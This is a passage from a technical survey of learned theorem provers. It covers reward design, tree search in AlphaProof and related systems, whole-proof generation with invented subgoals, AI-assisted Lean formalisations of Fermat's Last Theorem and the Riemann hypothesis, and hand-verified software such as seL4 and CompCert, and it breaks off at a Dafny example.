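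QEDCartographer proved 21.4% of about 12,000 test theorems, compared with 19.8% for Proverbot9001, the best earlier system of its kind. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues also gave Proverbot9001 the other improvements in QEDCartographer but kept its original search. QEDCartographer still proved 226 more theorems than this version, a gain of 9%. The learned estimates therefore seem to help when they guide the search directly, but the experiment doesn't test them as rewards for training a policy.

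School algebra already has a simple measure of progress: the number of symbols and links in an equation's expression tree. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving*, O'Keeffe (2026) rewards an agent for reducing this number. Apart from discounting, the reward is a difference of potentials, so an agent that complicates an equation and then simplifies it again earns no net reward.

The agent still got stuck, and in one class of equations, 93% of its failures on a larger benchmark ended in a loop of one or two actions. O'Keeffe had added a penalty of 0.1 for repeating the previous action. With the same three random seeds, the agent solved 49% of the test equations with the penalty and 89% without it, and it did worse with the penalty on every seed. Three runs are few for a method whose results vary a lot, but the gap is far larger than any in the Lean experiments. The result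 suggests that designers should test even small, reasonable-looking penalties.

Intermediate rewards are most useful when an agent rarely finishes a proof and can't gain from them without finishing one. Kim and Yun's penalties meet both conditions but brought only small gains. Rewards discourage an agent from finishing when it can collect them repeatedly, as TacticZero's rules seem to allow. TacticZero could avoid this by using a potential based on the estimated chance of completing its most promising fringe, and setting that potential to zero when the attempt ends. Proving a subgoal would then earn a reward if it improved that chance, but proving the same subgoal again from an old fringe would earn nothing.

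## Tree search over goals in AlphaProof and its relatives

TacticZero stores each partial proof as a separate list of goals, called a fringe, so a subgoal it has proved in one fringe is still open in the others. AlphaProof and several related provers avoid this by keeping all the goals in one tree. They replace TacticZero's softmax over fringes with Monte Carlo tree search, which TacticToe also used, and they use a language model to write the tactics.

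### One tree instead of many lists

The tree is called an AND-OR tree. An OR node is a goal, which needs only one successful tactic. An AND node is the result of a tactic that produced several subgoals, all of which need proofs. In the toy proof, the theorem p ∧ q ⇒ p ∧ q is an OR node, and `strip_tac` leads from it to an AND node with the subgoals p ⇒ q ⇒ p and p ⇒ q ⇒ q. Once `simp` has proved the first subgoal, that subgoal counts as proved in every partial proof that contains it.

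The saving grows quickly. Suppose a tactic produces two subgoals and the search tries ten tactics on each. Each subgoal can be left untouched or continued with any of its ten tactics, so there are 11 × 11 = 121 partial proofs. Storing them as fringes would take 121 lists, but building the tree takes only 21 tactic applications, the original one plus ten on each subgoal.

Kripner and Straka (2026) call this factorized search in *NanoProof*. It works only if the subgoals are independent. When Lean subgoals share an unknown expression, such as the number *m* in 2 ≤ *m* and *m* ≤ 5, these provers keep those subgoals in a single node.

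### One round of the search

AlphaProof is a Lean prover from Google DeepMind. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. The prover's search repeats three steps: selection, expansion and backup.

In selection, AlphaProof walks down from the theorem. At each goal, it follows the tactic with the highest score:

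score = γⁿ⁻¹ + c × prior × √(visits to the goal) / (1 + visits to this tactic)

Here *n* is the estimated number of steps left, including this tactic, and γ is 0.99. The first term is 1 for a tactic that finishes the proof and 0.91 for one that seems to leave nine more steps. The second term, as in TacticToe, favors likely tactics that the search has rarely followed.

At an AND node, AlphaProof chooses a subgoal instead of a tactic. It replaces the first term with 1 − γⁿ⁻¹, which favors the unproved subgoal that looks hardest. This makes sense because work on the easy subgoals is wasted if the hardest one is impossible. TacticZero always takes the first goal in the list.

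The preference for hard subgoals is mild. Suppose one subgoal seems to need ten steps and another two, and these estimates stay fixed. With the settings Hubert and colleagues published, the harder subgoal gets about 60 of the first 100 visits.

Expansion begins when the walk reaches a goal that has no tactics yet. The network writes six tactics for it. AlphaProof runs them in Lean, discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same result. The network also estimates how many steps it will take to prove the goal.

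A language model can write any tactic with any arguments, so the first six it samples may not include a good one. AlphaProof therefore samples more tactics for goals it visits often. Under the published settings, a goal gets its second batch of tactics after about 2,150 visits, compared with about 46 in NanoProof.

During backup, the search passes the new estimate back up the path. At each goal it averages the estimate with earlier ones, but at an AND node it passes up only the estimate of the hardest subgoal.

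### Why the hardest subgoal sets the value

Suppose AlphaProof can apply two tactics to a goal, and each produces three subgoals:

| Tactic | Estimated steps for its three subgoals | Hardest | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 and 10 | 10 | 12 | 4 |
| B | 5, 5 and 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |

AlphaProof prefers B, while a search that used the sum or the average would prefer A. Suppose AlphaProof tries A anyway and proves the two easy subgoals. A's value stays at 10 because the hard subgoal is no closer to a proof. If AlphaProof then finds that the hard subgoal needs only three steps, A's value falls towards 3 and AlphaProof prefers A to B. If the hard subgoal is false, proving the other two can't improve A's value.

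AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, but when a goal splits, only the subgoal with the longest proof counts. The total therefore measures the depth of the proof tree, not the number of tactics in it. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the subgoals would be more natural, but they chose depth because it encourages the agent to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty.

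The disadvantage is that three subgoals of ten steps each count the same as one such subgoal, although they take more work and give the search more chances to fail. QEDCartographer multiplies the values, which amounts to adding up the steps, so it would count all three.

A fixed penalty per tactic also encourages the agent to do more in each tactic. Wang and colleagues use the same rule for AND nodes in Reap, the search behind their small Lean prover. Across 151 problems proved both before and after reinforcement learning, the average proof shrank from 21.7 steps to 5.2, but the median tactic grew from 19 characters to 66 and took 3.6 times as long to run. Some of this change reflects better planning, such as stating useful intermediate results. But Wang and colleagues warn that a proof with fewer steps may need just as much computation.

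### HyperTree Proof Search

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) describes an important predecessor of AlphaProof from Meta. The system used a language model of about 600 million parameters to write tactics as text. The same model also acted as a critic, estimating the probability that the search could prove a given goal.

Their search multiplies the subgoals' probabilities, as TacticToe did after Gauthier's 2021 change, so the hardest subgoal affects the product most, but the others affect it too.

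HyperTree Proof Search also selects goals differently from AlphaProof. When a tactic produces several subgoals, the search follows all of them at once and expands a whole partial proof in each round. Lample and colleagues worried that following one subgoal at a time could neglect a subgoal that looks easy but is impossible. AlphaProof follows one at a time, but it prefers hard subgoals only mildly, so it still visits the easy-looking ones.

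Lample and colleagues trained the model while it searched, sending updated weights to the provers every five minutes. They tested it in Lean and in Metamath, a very simple proof system. With 32 attempts per theorem, training raised the share of Metamath test theorems the model proved from 61.2% to 72.4%. The model also proved 82.6% of a separate set of theorems at least once during training, when it was given their statements but not their proofs. In Lean, it solved 41.0% of the MiniF2F test problems with 64 attempts each, compared with 36.6% for the best earlier system, OpenAI's GPT-f.

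They also tested how to train the critic. In a small environment for proving identities such as cosh(3x) = 4 cosh(x)³ − 3 cosh(x), they compared three versions:

| Critic | Identities proved during training |
|---|---|
| Trained on the search's own estimates for unfinished goals | 78.1% |
| None | 65.6% |
| Trained to treat every unfinished goal as unprovable | 63.1% |

The last version did worse than having no critic. Gauthier had labeled unfinished goals this way for TacticToe, which may be one reason his network helped so little.

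The choice of proofs to learn from mattered even more. The model proved 78.1% of the identities when it learned only from the shortest proof it had found for each goal, compared with 40.6% when it learned from every proof it had found. Piotrowski and Urban had seen a similar benefit from short proofs in premise selection.

### How AlphaProof learned

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. Hubert and colleagues first trained it on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on 300,000 examples of tactics from Mathlib. Most of its ability came from the reinforcement learning that followed, which required a huge supply of problems.

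People have formalized far too few problems for AlphaProof to learn from, so Hubert and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate ordinary mathematical problems into Lean. It turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements, including several versions of each problem. On 50 olympiad problems, its translation was right 60% of the time, but only 33% of the time in combinatorics.

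Many of the 80 million statements are therefore mistranslations, but AlphaProof can still learn from them because each is a precise statement it can try to prove or disprove. Half of its attempts aim for a disproof. A mistranslation would matter much more to someone who wanted the answer to the original problem.

The training program chooses problems near the edge of AlphaProof's ability by giving each a weight:

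| AlphaProof's record on the problem | Weight |
|---|---|
| New, tried fewer than 8 times, or solved only sometimes | 1 |
| Tried at least 8 times and still unsolved | 0.1 |
| Proved 12 times in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

An attempt starts with a budget of 250 search rounds. Each recent failure on the problem raises the budget by 17%, up to 16,000 rounds.

Failed attempts affect which problem comes next, but the network doesn't train on them. In this respect AlphaProof resembles DeepHOL more than TacticZero. The network therefore learns to estimate proof length only from goals that have a proof, so it may underestimate how hard a false goal is. The search has to correct the estimate by trying tactics and finding that none of them brings a proof closer. The critic in HyperTree Proof Search did train on goals where every tactic had failed, with a target value of 0.

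The main reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. Translating the problems took another 100,000 TPU-days.

### Training on variants of one problem

If a long search fails, AlphaProof can keep training on the problem it is trying to solve, a method Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. Promising variants serve as starting points for more, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof then practises on the variants and the original problem, using the same reinforcement learning as before.

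The method gives the agent something to learn from when it can't solve the original problem. Some variants are easy enough for it to prove, and it may learn tactics from those proofs that also work on the harder ones.

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on a corrected version of MiniF2F, past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) without geometry, and problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition:

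| Average compute per problem | MiniF2F | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

On the IMO problems, 360 times as much search increased the share AlphaProof solved by 10.5 percentage points. Switching to 50 TPU-days of training on variants, which took 100 times as much compute as the larger search, added another 10.2 points. The benefit depended on the subject. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the number theory problems but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems.

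The same pattern appeared at the 2024 olympiad. AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem after training for two or three days on variants of each. One of the three was the hardest problem of the competition, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. That July, Google DeepMind (2024) announced the combined score of 28 out of 42, one point short of gold, as the first silver-medal-level result by an AI system.

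Experts translated the olympiad problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof had been trained to disprove statements as well as prove them, and it quickly disproved most of the wrong candidates. It took far longer on the problems than the contestants were allowed.

### A much cheaper version

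Hubert and colleagues say that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups. Kripner and Straka, at Charles University in Prague, built NanoProof to make the same kind of prover affordable, and released its code, data and weights. NanoProof has 1 billion parameters and follows AlphaProof's search closely. Its reinforcement learning took 45 hours on four accelerators.

NanoProof solved 50.8% of the MiniF2F test problems with 16 attempts each (pass@16). This is better than HyperTree Proof Search, which used about 90 times as much compute, but far below AlphaProof. Kripner and Straka estimate that AlphaProof used about 63,000 times as much compute as NanoProof, including translating the problems and the most compute-intensive training on variants. The ratio is still about 17,000 if we count only AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning.

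Kripner and Straka describe several techniques for making a small search more effective. One is cycle detection, which prevents the same endless rewriting that DeepHOL avoided by storing each subgoal only once. NanoProof discards any tactic that leads back to a goal higher up the same path, because any proof containing such a loop would still work with the loop removed. In one run, this removed 18% of the otherwise valid tactics.

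A language model often writes the same tactic more than once, and in one run this left 32% of nodes with fewer different tactics than intended. To make the tactics more varied, NanoProof limits how many can begin with the same token. This raised the success rate on the MiniF2F validation problems by 2.0 percentage points, or about five problems. The test allowed only 16 search rounds per problem, and the gain may be smaller in a longer search, which has more chances to find a missing tactic.

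Tactics that begin differently can still do the same thing. *3D-Prover* (Lamont, Norrish and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by filtering a language model's suggestions before running them in the prover. The filter learns from earlier proof attempts to predict how a tactic will change the goal, whether it will fail and how long it will take. It then selects tactics that look promising and have different predicted effects.

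NanoProof also simplifies each proof before learning from it, by trying to remove tactics one at a time. This shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. One 30-step proof that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) shrank to three steps. The experiments with HyperTree Proof Search suggest that shorter proofs are better training data, but Kripner and Straka didn't have the compute to measure how simplification or cycle detection affected the success rate.

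### Whether simpler search is enough

Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, argue that a strong language model doesn't need Monte Carlo search or a critic. Their prover uses best-first search, which keeps a queue of partial proofs and always continues the one with the highest score. As in TacticZero, each partial proof is a complete list of open goals. Its score depends only on how likely the language model considered the tactics that led to it:

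score = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L) / L^α

Here *L* is the number of tactics so far, p₁ to p_L are their probabilities, and α is a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how much the search favors long proofs. Suppose one partial proof has ten tactics, each with probability 0.5, and another has two, each with probability 0.1. If α is 0, their scores are −6.9 and −4.6, so the search continues the short one even though each of its steps was unlikely. If α is 0.5, the scores are −2.2 and −3.3, so the search continues the long one.

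BFS-Prover solved 70.8% of the MiniF2F test problems with 2,048 attempts each, and 72.95% when Xin and colleagues combined the results from several values of α. These were the best results in their comparison:

| System | Search | Tactics generated per problem, at most | MiniF2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFS-Prover | best-first, no critic | 2.5 million | 70.8% |
| HunyuanProver | best-first, with a critic | 1.9 million | 68.4% |
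| InternLM2.5-StepProver | best-first, with a critic | 4.9 million | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | Monte Carlo | 0.2 million | 63.5% |

The only system in the table that used Monte Carlo search had less than a tenth of BFS-Prover's budget. However, BFS-Prover solved 65.0% with 64 attempts, or about 77,000 tactics, so its larger budget doesn't explain the whole difference. Xin and colleagues also point out that a critic roughly doubles the number of model calls, and the table doesn't count these extra calls.

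The systems used different language models and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the search. It also includes no prover that searches an AND-OR tree. Kripner and Straka therefore consider it an open question whether the result would hold for factorized search with a trained critic. They also ask whether search with small models can compete with large language models at equal compute. Models that write whole proofs now score much higher than NanoProof on MiniF2F, but they took far more compute to train. Even BFS-Prover started from a language model whose original training took about 2,000 times as much compute as all of NanoProof's training.

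Direct tests of the critic give mixed results. Removing the critic from HyperTree Proof Search lowered the success rate by about five percentage points on Metamath test theorems and by 12.5 points on identities. In Reap, Wang and colleagues replaced every value estimate with zero, and the number of MiniF2F problems solved with 32 attempts fell only from 195 to 193 out of 244. The estimates made the proofs about 6% shorter.

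Reap's result fits the view of Xin and colleagues, since a model that usually suggests good tactics has less need for a critic to choose among them. But Wang and colleagues turned the critic off only for the test, after it had guided the searches that produced the training data. The search budget was also large. Reap solved 188 problems with a sixteenth of the rounds, so there were few problems left on which better guidance could make a difference.

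Neither experiment compares an AND-OR tree with a queue of whole goal lists. A fair comparison would use the same language model for both, with and without a critic, and give every version the same total compute. The advantage of the tree should be greatest on proofs that split into many independent subgoals, which are more common in the verification of large programs than in short competition problems.

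## Language models that write whole proofs and set their own subgoals

AlphaProof and similar systems use a language model to generate one tactic at a time, and Lean returns what is left to prove after each one. A language model can instead write the whole proof before Lean checks it. This approach, called whole-proof generation, produced most of the record scores on proof benchmarks in 2025. It also made stating intermediate claims a natural way for a model to plan its proof.

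### One text instead of separate decisions

TacticZero used separate networks to choose a partial proof, a tactic and the tactic's arguments. A whole-proof model has only one kind of decision, which token to write next. If *x* is the theorem and y₁, …, y_N are the tokens of the proof, the probability of the proof is

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_N | x, y₁, …, y_N₋₁)

This formula does not include the current goal. As Kripner and Straka point out in their paper on NanoProof, the model therefore has to work out what the earlier steps have left to prove, as well as choose the next step. In the toy proof of p ∧ q ⇒ p ∧ q, it would have to infer that `strip_tac` leaves two goals. That is easy, but after ten rewriting steps on a long formula, the model may well be wrong about the goal.

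A rough calculation shows how much the missing feedback can lower the chance of finding a proof. Suppose a proof needs 20 tactics and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. A complete attempt is right 12% of the time, and two attempts raise the chance to 23%. If Lean checks each tactic immediately and the model can try each one twice, the chance is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, using no more tactics than two complete attempts. Real provers gain less because Lean rejects invalid tactics but not useless ones, and a model that picks a wrong tactic for a goal once is likely to do so again.

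Whole-proof generation doesn't need a search program or a collection of recorded goals, so developers can use the strongest general-purpose model available without adapting it.

### Inventing a subgoal

In Lean, the command `have` states an intermediate claim in the middle of a proof. The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and Lean accepts it with a warning. Together they let a model write a sketch, such as this one for a simple problem about two real numbers:

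```
theorem product (x y : ℝ) (h : x + y = 10) (k : x - y = 4) :
    x * y = 21 := by
  have h1 : x = 7 := by sorry
  have h2 : y = 3 := by sorry
  norm_num [h1, h2]
```

The last line multiplies the two values. To finish the proof, replace each `sorry` with `linarith`, a tactic for linear equations and inequalities.

TacticZero could not have written this sketch. Its subgoals all came from tactics, so it chose among a few goals already on the list, and a correct tactic guaranteed that proving its subgoals would prove the original goal. Here the model has to generate the claim x = 7 itself, prove it, and show that it helps prove the theorem. This is the cut-formula problem that Wu's thesis took up after TacticZero. AlphaProof's network can also write `have`, but only as one tactic among many, with no plan for the whole proof.

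Lean can check part of a sketch before anyone fills in the gaps. In the example, it confirms that the two claims imply the theorem. But it would also accept a sketch that claimed x = 21 and y = 1, since their product is also 21. Both claims are false, and a prover could use its whole search budget trying to prove them. An invented claim can also be true but useless, or as hard to prove as the theorem itself.

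### How DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned from sketches

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, trained a whole-proof model on sketches of this kind. They began with DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters. It could plan a proof in ordinary language and translate the steps into Lean statements, but it was poor at writing complete Lean proofs, so they asked it only for sketches, with a `sorry` after each claim.

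A much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, then tried to prove each claim, using earlier claims as assumptions if needed. In the example, the second task would be to prove y = 3 given x + y = 10, x − y = 4 and x = 7. Once the small model had proved every claim, the training program combined the proofs into one complete proof.

The model also practiced on the claims themselves, in two versions. One version included the earlier claims as assumptions. The other left them out, so the model had to prove y = 3 from the two original equations alone. This produced many problems that were related to the original theorems but easier.

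The most valuable training examples came from theorems that the small model couldn't prove in one piece but could prove claim by claim. For each one, Ren and colleagues joined the complete proof to DeepSeek-V3's written reasoning. They trained the 671-billion-parameter prover on these few hundred examples and a larger set of proofs without reasoning.

Ren and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning. In each round, it wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems and received a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean accepted and 0 otherwise. Its final proofs often didn't follow the plan it had just written, so early in training they also penalized proofs that left out any of the planned claims. They report that this penalty improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps, but give no figures for training without it.

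### What the written plan added

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 can write out its reasoning before the proof or write the proof alone. Ren and colleagues tested both modes on the 244 MiniF2F test problems:

| Model | 1 attempt | 32 attempts | 1,024 attempts | 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 671 billion parameters, with reasoning | 61.9% | 82.4% | 86.6% | 88.9% |
| 671 billion parameters, proof only | 59.5% | 73.8% | 76.7% | 78.3% |
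| 7 billion parameters, with reasoning | 58.6% | 75.6% | 79.9% | 82.0% |
| 7 billion parameters, proof only | 55.5% | 68.0% | 73.2% | 75.0% |

The reasoning makes the large model's output about nine times as long, averaging 6,752 tokens instead of 762, but it is still the better use of computation. With reasoning, 32 attempts take about 216,000 tokens and solve 82.4% of the problems, while 8,192 attempts without it take over 6 million tokens and solve 78.3%. Some of this advantage may come from the reinforcement learning, which Ren and colleagues describe only for the reasoning mode.

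More attempts bring smaller and smaller gains. If a model proves a theorem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For a theorem that the model proves once in 1,000 attempts, that chance is 3% with 32 attempts and almost 100% with 8,192. Going from 32 attempts to 8,192 solved only about 16 more problems, so few of the remaining problems had even a 1-in-1,000 chance of being proved on each attempt.

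The large model still failed to solve most harder problems. It solved 37.1% of the ProofNet test problems with 1,024 attempts each, and 49 of the 658 Putnam competition problems in the PutnamBench benchmark.

Ren and colleagues did not train a comparable model without sketches, so we can't tell from their results how much the invented subgoals helped. A later version of BFS-Prover allows a more direct comparison. According to figures that Kripner and Straka collected, its 32-billion-parameter model solved 86.1% of MiniF2F on its own and 95.1% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a planner, a gain of about 22 problems. Some of that gain may come from the planner's greater knowledge of mathematics, since it is a much stronger model than the prover.

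### Lemmas that outlast a failed attempt

A claim inside a proof is normally lost if the rest of the proof fails. Seed-Prover, a system from ByteDance, avoids this by stating each claim as a separate lemma before the main theorem. In the example above, the first claim would become:

```
lemma x_is_seven (x y : ℝ) (h : x + y = 10) (k : x - y = 4) :
    x = 7 := by linarith
```

The lemma has to repeat the assumptions because it stands alone, but standing alone lets Seed-Prover keep it when the main proof fails. According to *Seed-Prover* (2025), this style also lets the system track which lemmas it still has to prove, work on them independently, and combine lemmas from different attempts.

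The last benefit can be very large. Suppose a theorem depends on three hard lemmas, and the model proves each one in 10% of attempts. If it has to prove all three in a single text, it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, so 30 attempts give a 3% chance. If the system keeps every lemma it proves, 30 attempts at each give an 88% chance of having all three. AlphaProof gets the same advantage from its tree, where a subgoal stays proved.

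Seed-Prover also revises each whole proof it writes until Lean accepts it, according to *Aristotle* (2025), which describes a rival prover of the same name. Aristotle builds a proof one step at a time, using a tree search guided by a model that reasons in ordinary language. Both systems reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with formal proofs. Over the previous two years, the lead on other benchmarks had switched between the two approaches.

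*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) argues that provers should check their work in Lean less often than after every tactic but more often than after each complete proof. Its prover is therefore an agent that sends Lean one lemma at a time. ByteDance trained a separate model to turn a proof in ordinary language into a Lean sketch.

MiniF2F can no longer separate the best provers. Seed-Prover solved 99.6% of it, or all but one of the 244 test problems.

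### From one theorem to a whole project

Human teams also use sketches for large formal proofs. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "blueprint", a map of the formal statements in a proof and how they depend on one another. Volunteers had been spending a few hours at a time on the goals in a blueprint for the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers.

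In 2026, AI agents began to complete projects of this kind. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its AI model Claude, working largely autonomously, wrote the first complete formal proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

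Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, compiled Claude's proof, confirmed that it checks out and discussed it in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post. He had £1 million in funding over five years for a human-led formalization of a more modern proof. Claude followed a 1995 exposition of the original argument, so the main intermediate results came from the literature, but it still had to supply the many smaller claims that papers leave to the reader. The proof covers only prime exponents from 17 up. An earlier Lean project had already dealt with the smaller odd primes, and its theorem could be reused in the same way as a lemma kept from an earlier attempt.

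Buzzard concludes that the result adds essentially nothing to mathematics, since few people doubted the theorem, but adds a lot to what we know about automatic formalization.

### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

The Riemann hypothesis was a much harder test because there was no published proof to follow. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed.

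On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and no ordinary paper. The next day, in Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct on four grounds:

- Experts had carefully vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis.
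- Dozens of people had compiled the proof without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the proof ends in exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent.

The number theorist Michael Rubinstein also checked it, and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. These theorems include the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. An independent checker then accepted all 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on.

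Alpöge steered the work towards an analogy with a simpler case, and Claude found many of the later steps. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays Quanta Magazine's comparison of these months of expert guidance with OpenAI's release that October of 377 mathematical results, most of which came from a single prompt. So by late 2026, some research results needed almost no human planning, but the most famous one still had a good deal of it.

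### How the Riemann proof breaks down

The released files show how the parts of the finished proof fit together, but not how Claude found them. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the proof into 14 components and describes it as one hard estimate followed by two well-understood steps. The estimate puts an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers. The first step uses this limit to rule out zeros to the right of the critical line, and the second uses a symmetry of the zeta function to rule them out on the left.

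The guide's makers checked the last two steps in Lean with the estimate as an assumption, so the result is in effect an enormous proof sketch with one `sorry`. Rubinstein is writing a human-readable account that breaks down the estimate. A 265-page draft reduces its main inequality to 13 hypotheses in classical terms but doesn't fully prove any of them.

Many agents could in principle have shared the work. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a map of the files, shows that the longest chain of files in which each depends on the next has 203 links. The files therefore fall into roughly 200 layers, averaging more than 800 files each, and files in the same layer don't depend on one another. Different agents could write the files in a layer at the same time, as long as they had agreed on the statements in the layers below.

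Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, including established theories that Lean's library lacked. Volunteers tried to shorten the proof by deleting everything the main theorems don't use, but this removed only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

Rewriting worked far better. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. They also released a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein found that the short version proves exactly the same five theorems, and six checkers accepted it. According to Jay, it takes one to two hours to build on an ordinary 12-core computer, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful server.

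DeepHOL and NanoProof also shortened their proofs, but only by removing unnecessary premises or steps. That method could save little in the Riemann proof because nearly every part of the original was in use. Making the proof much shorter required reorganizing it.

### Which lessons carried over from smaller provers

Feedback from the prover is still essential, but the strongest systems get it after writing longer pieces of a proof. TacticZero got feedback from HOL4 after every tactic, while Seed-Prover 1.5 gets it from Lean after every lemma. Checking longer pieces gives the model more room to plan, but checking shorter ones makes it easier to tell which step failed. The best length probably depends on how often the model makes mistakes, since a more reliable model can write more before checking.

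Search has also moved to larger units. Whole-proof models search by sampling more proofs, and lemma-based systems search over sets of claims. There is less evidence about which search method is best than about the value of planning, because most comparisons also vary the model and the budget.

Models that write whole proofs still need premise selection when the relevant theorems weren't in their training data. Ren and colleagues describe no separate selector in DeepSeek-Prover-V2, so the model has to recall the names of Mathlib theorems from its training. That doesn't work for theorems the system has only just proved. By the end of the Fermat project, Claude had 29,500 theorems of its own, none of them in its training data, and it had to find the relevant ones for each new step. Large software projects pose the same problem because they have their own definitions.

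Choosing problems of the right difficulty matters as much as before. Ren and colleagues trained only on hard theorems that the model could sometimes prove. As in Kim and Yun's experiments, the model learns nothing from the main reward if every attempt at a theorem fails. If the model proves a theorem in one of every 200 attempts on average, 32 attempts will all fail 85% of the time. AlphaProof deals with such theorems by practising on variants, and Ren and colleagues compare their use of subgoals to this. A subgoal that the model invents can therefore be useful even if the full proof fails, because it gives the model an easier problem to learn from.

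## Learned provers applied to software verification

Before learned provers could help, people verified several substantial programs by hand. Those projects show what the work involves and how much effort it takes.

### What people have verified by hand

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that manages memory and passes messages between programs. In 2009 its developers finished a proof in Isabelle that the kernel's C code does only what a formal specification allows. It follows that the kernel never crashes and never enters an infinite loop, provided that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of unverified code work correctly.

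The developers described the kernel at three levels of detail: an abstract specification, a more detailed one derived from a prototype, and the C code. Proving that the detailed specification agrees with the abstract one took 8 person-years, and proving that the C code agrees with the detailed specification took less than 3. About 80% of the 8 person-years went into invariants, which are statements about the kernel's data that stay true from one request to the next. For example, if object *x* refers to object *y*, then *y* contains a reference that leads back to *x*. The developers proved more than 150 invariants, most of which depend on others.

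Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built seL4, puts the verified code at 7,500 lines of C and the proof at 200,000 lines, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. The whole project, including design and programming, took 25 person-years, a figure often quoted for the proof alone. The proof took about 20 person-years, 9 of which went into general tools and libraries. Over the other 11, the team verified about three lines of C per person per working day. The developers estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take 6 person-years.

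The proofs now cover versions of seL4 for Arm, RISC-V and Intel processors, and for some versions they extend to the compiled machine code. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since 2009, although unverified parts have had some.

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved in Coq that if a source program has a well-defined behavior, the assembly code the compiler produces from it has the same behavior. In 2009 the development had 42,000 lines of Coq and had taken about 3 person-years. The compiler made up 14% of those lines and the correctness proof 76%, or more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler.

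CompCert decides which values to keep in the processor's few registers by dividing the work in the same way as a neural network and a prover's kernel. An unverified program proposes an allocation, and a small verified checker rejects it if two values share a register while the compiled program still needs both, so the developers did not have to prove anything about how the unverified program finds its answer.

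CakeML, the ML compiler mentioned earlier, was developed in HOL4. According to the CakeML project, the compiler has also compiled itself inside HOL4. This is possible because the compiler is a function in HOL4's logic, which HOL4 can apply to the compiler's own definition. The result is a machine-code program and a theorem that this program implements the compiler. CompCert, by comparison, relies on unverified tools to turn its Coq definitions into an executable program.

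### Why programs differ from olympiad problems

A theorem about a program may depend on thousands of lines of project code, with names that appear nowhere in a model's training data, whereas an olympiad problem is usually a few lines long and uses standard definitions. Lean checks each step, but *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) points out that the effects of a missing lemma or a poor decomposition may not show until many steps later.

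Programs also need invariants, which somebody has to invent. The simplest kind is the loop invariant. A loop can run any number of times, so a proof can't go through its passes one by one. Instead, the programmer gives a statement that is true before the first pass and stays true after every pass. The following program adds the first *n* odd numbers and promises that the result is *n*². It is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

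```
method SumOdd(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
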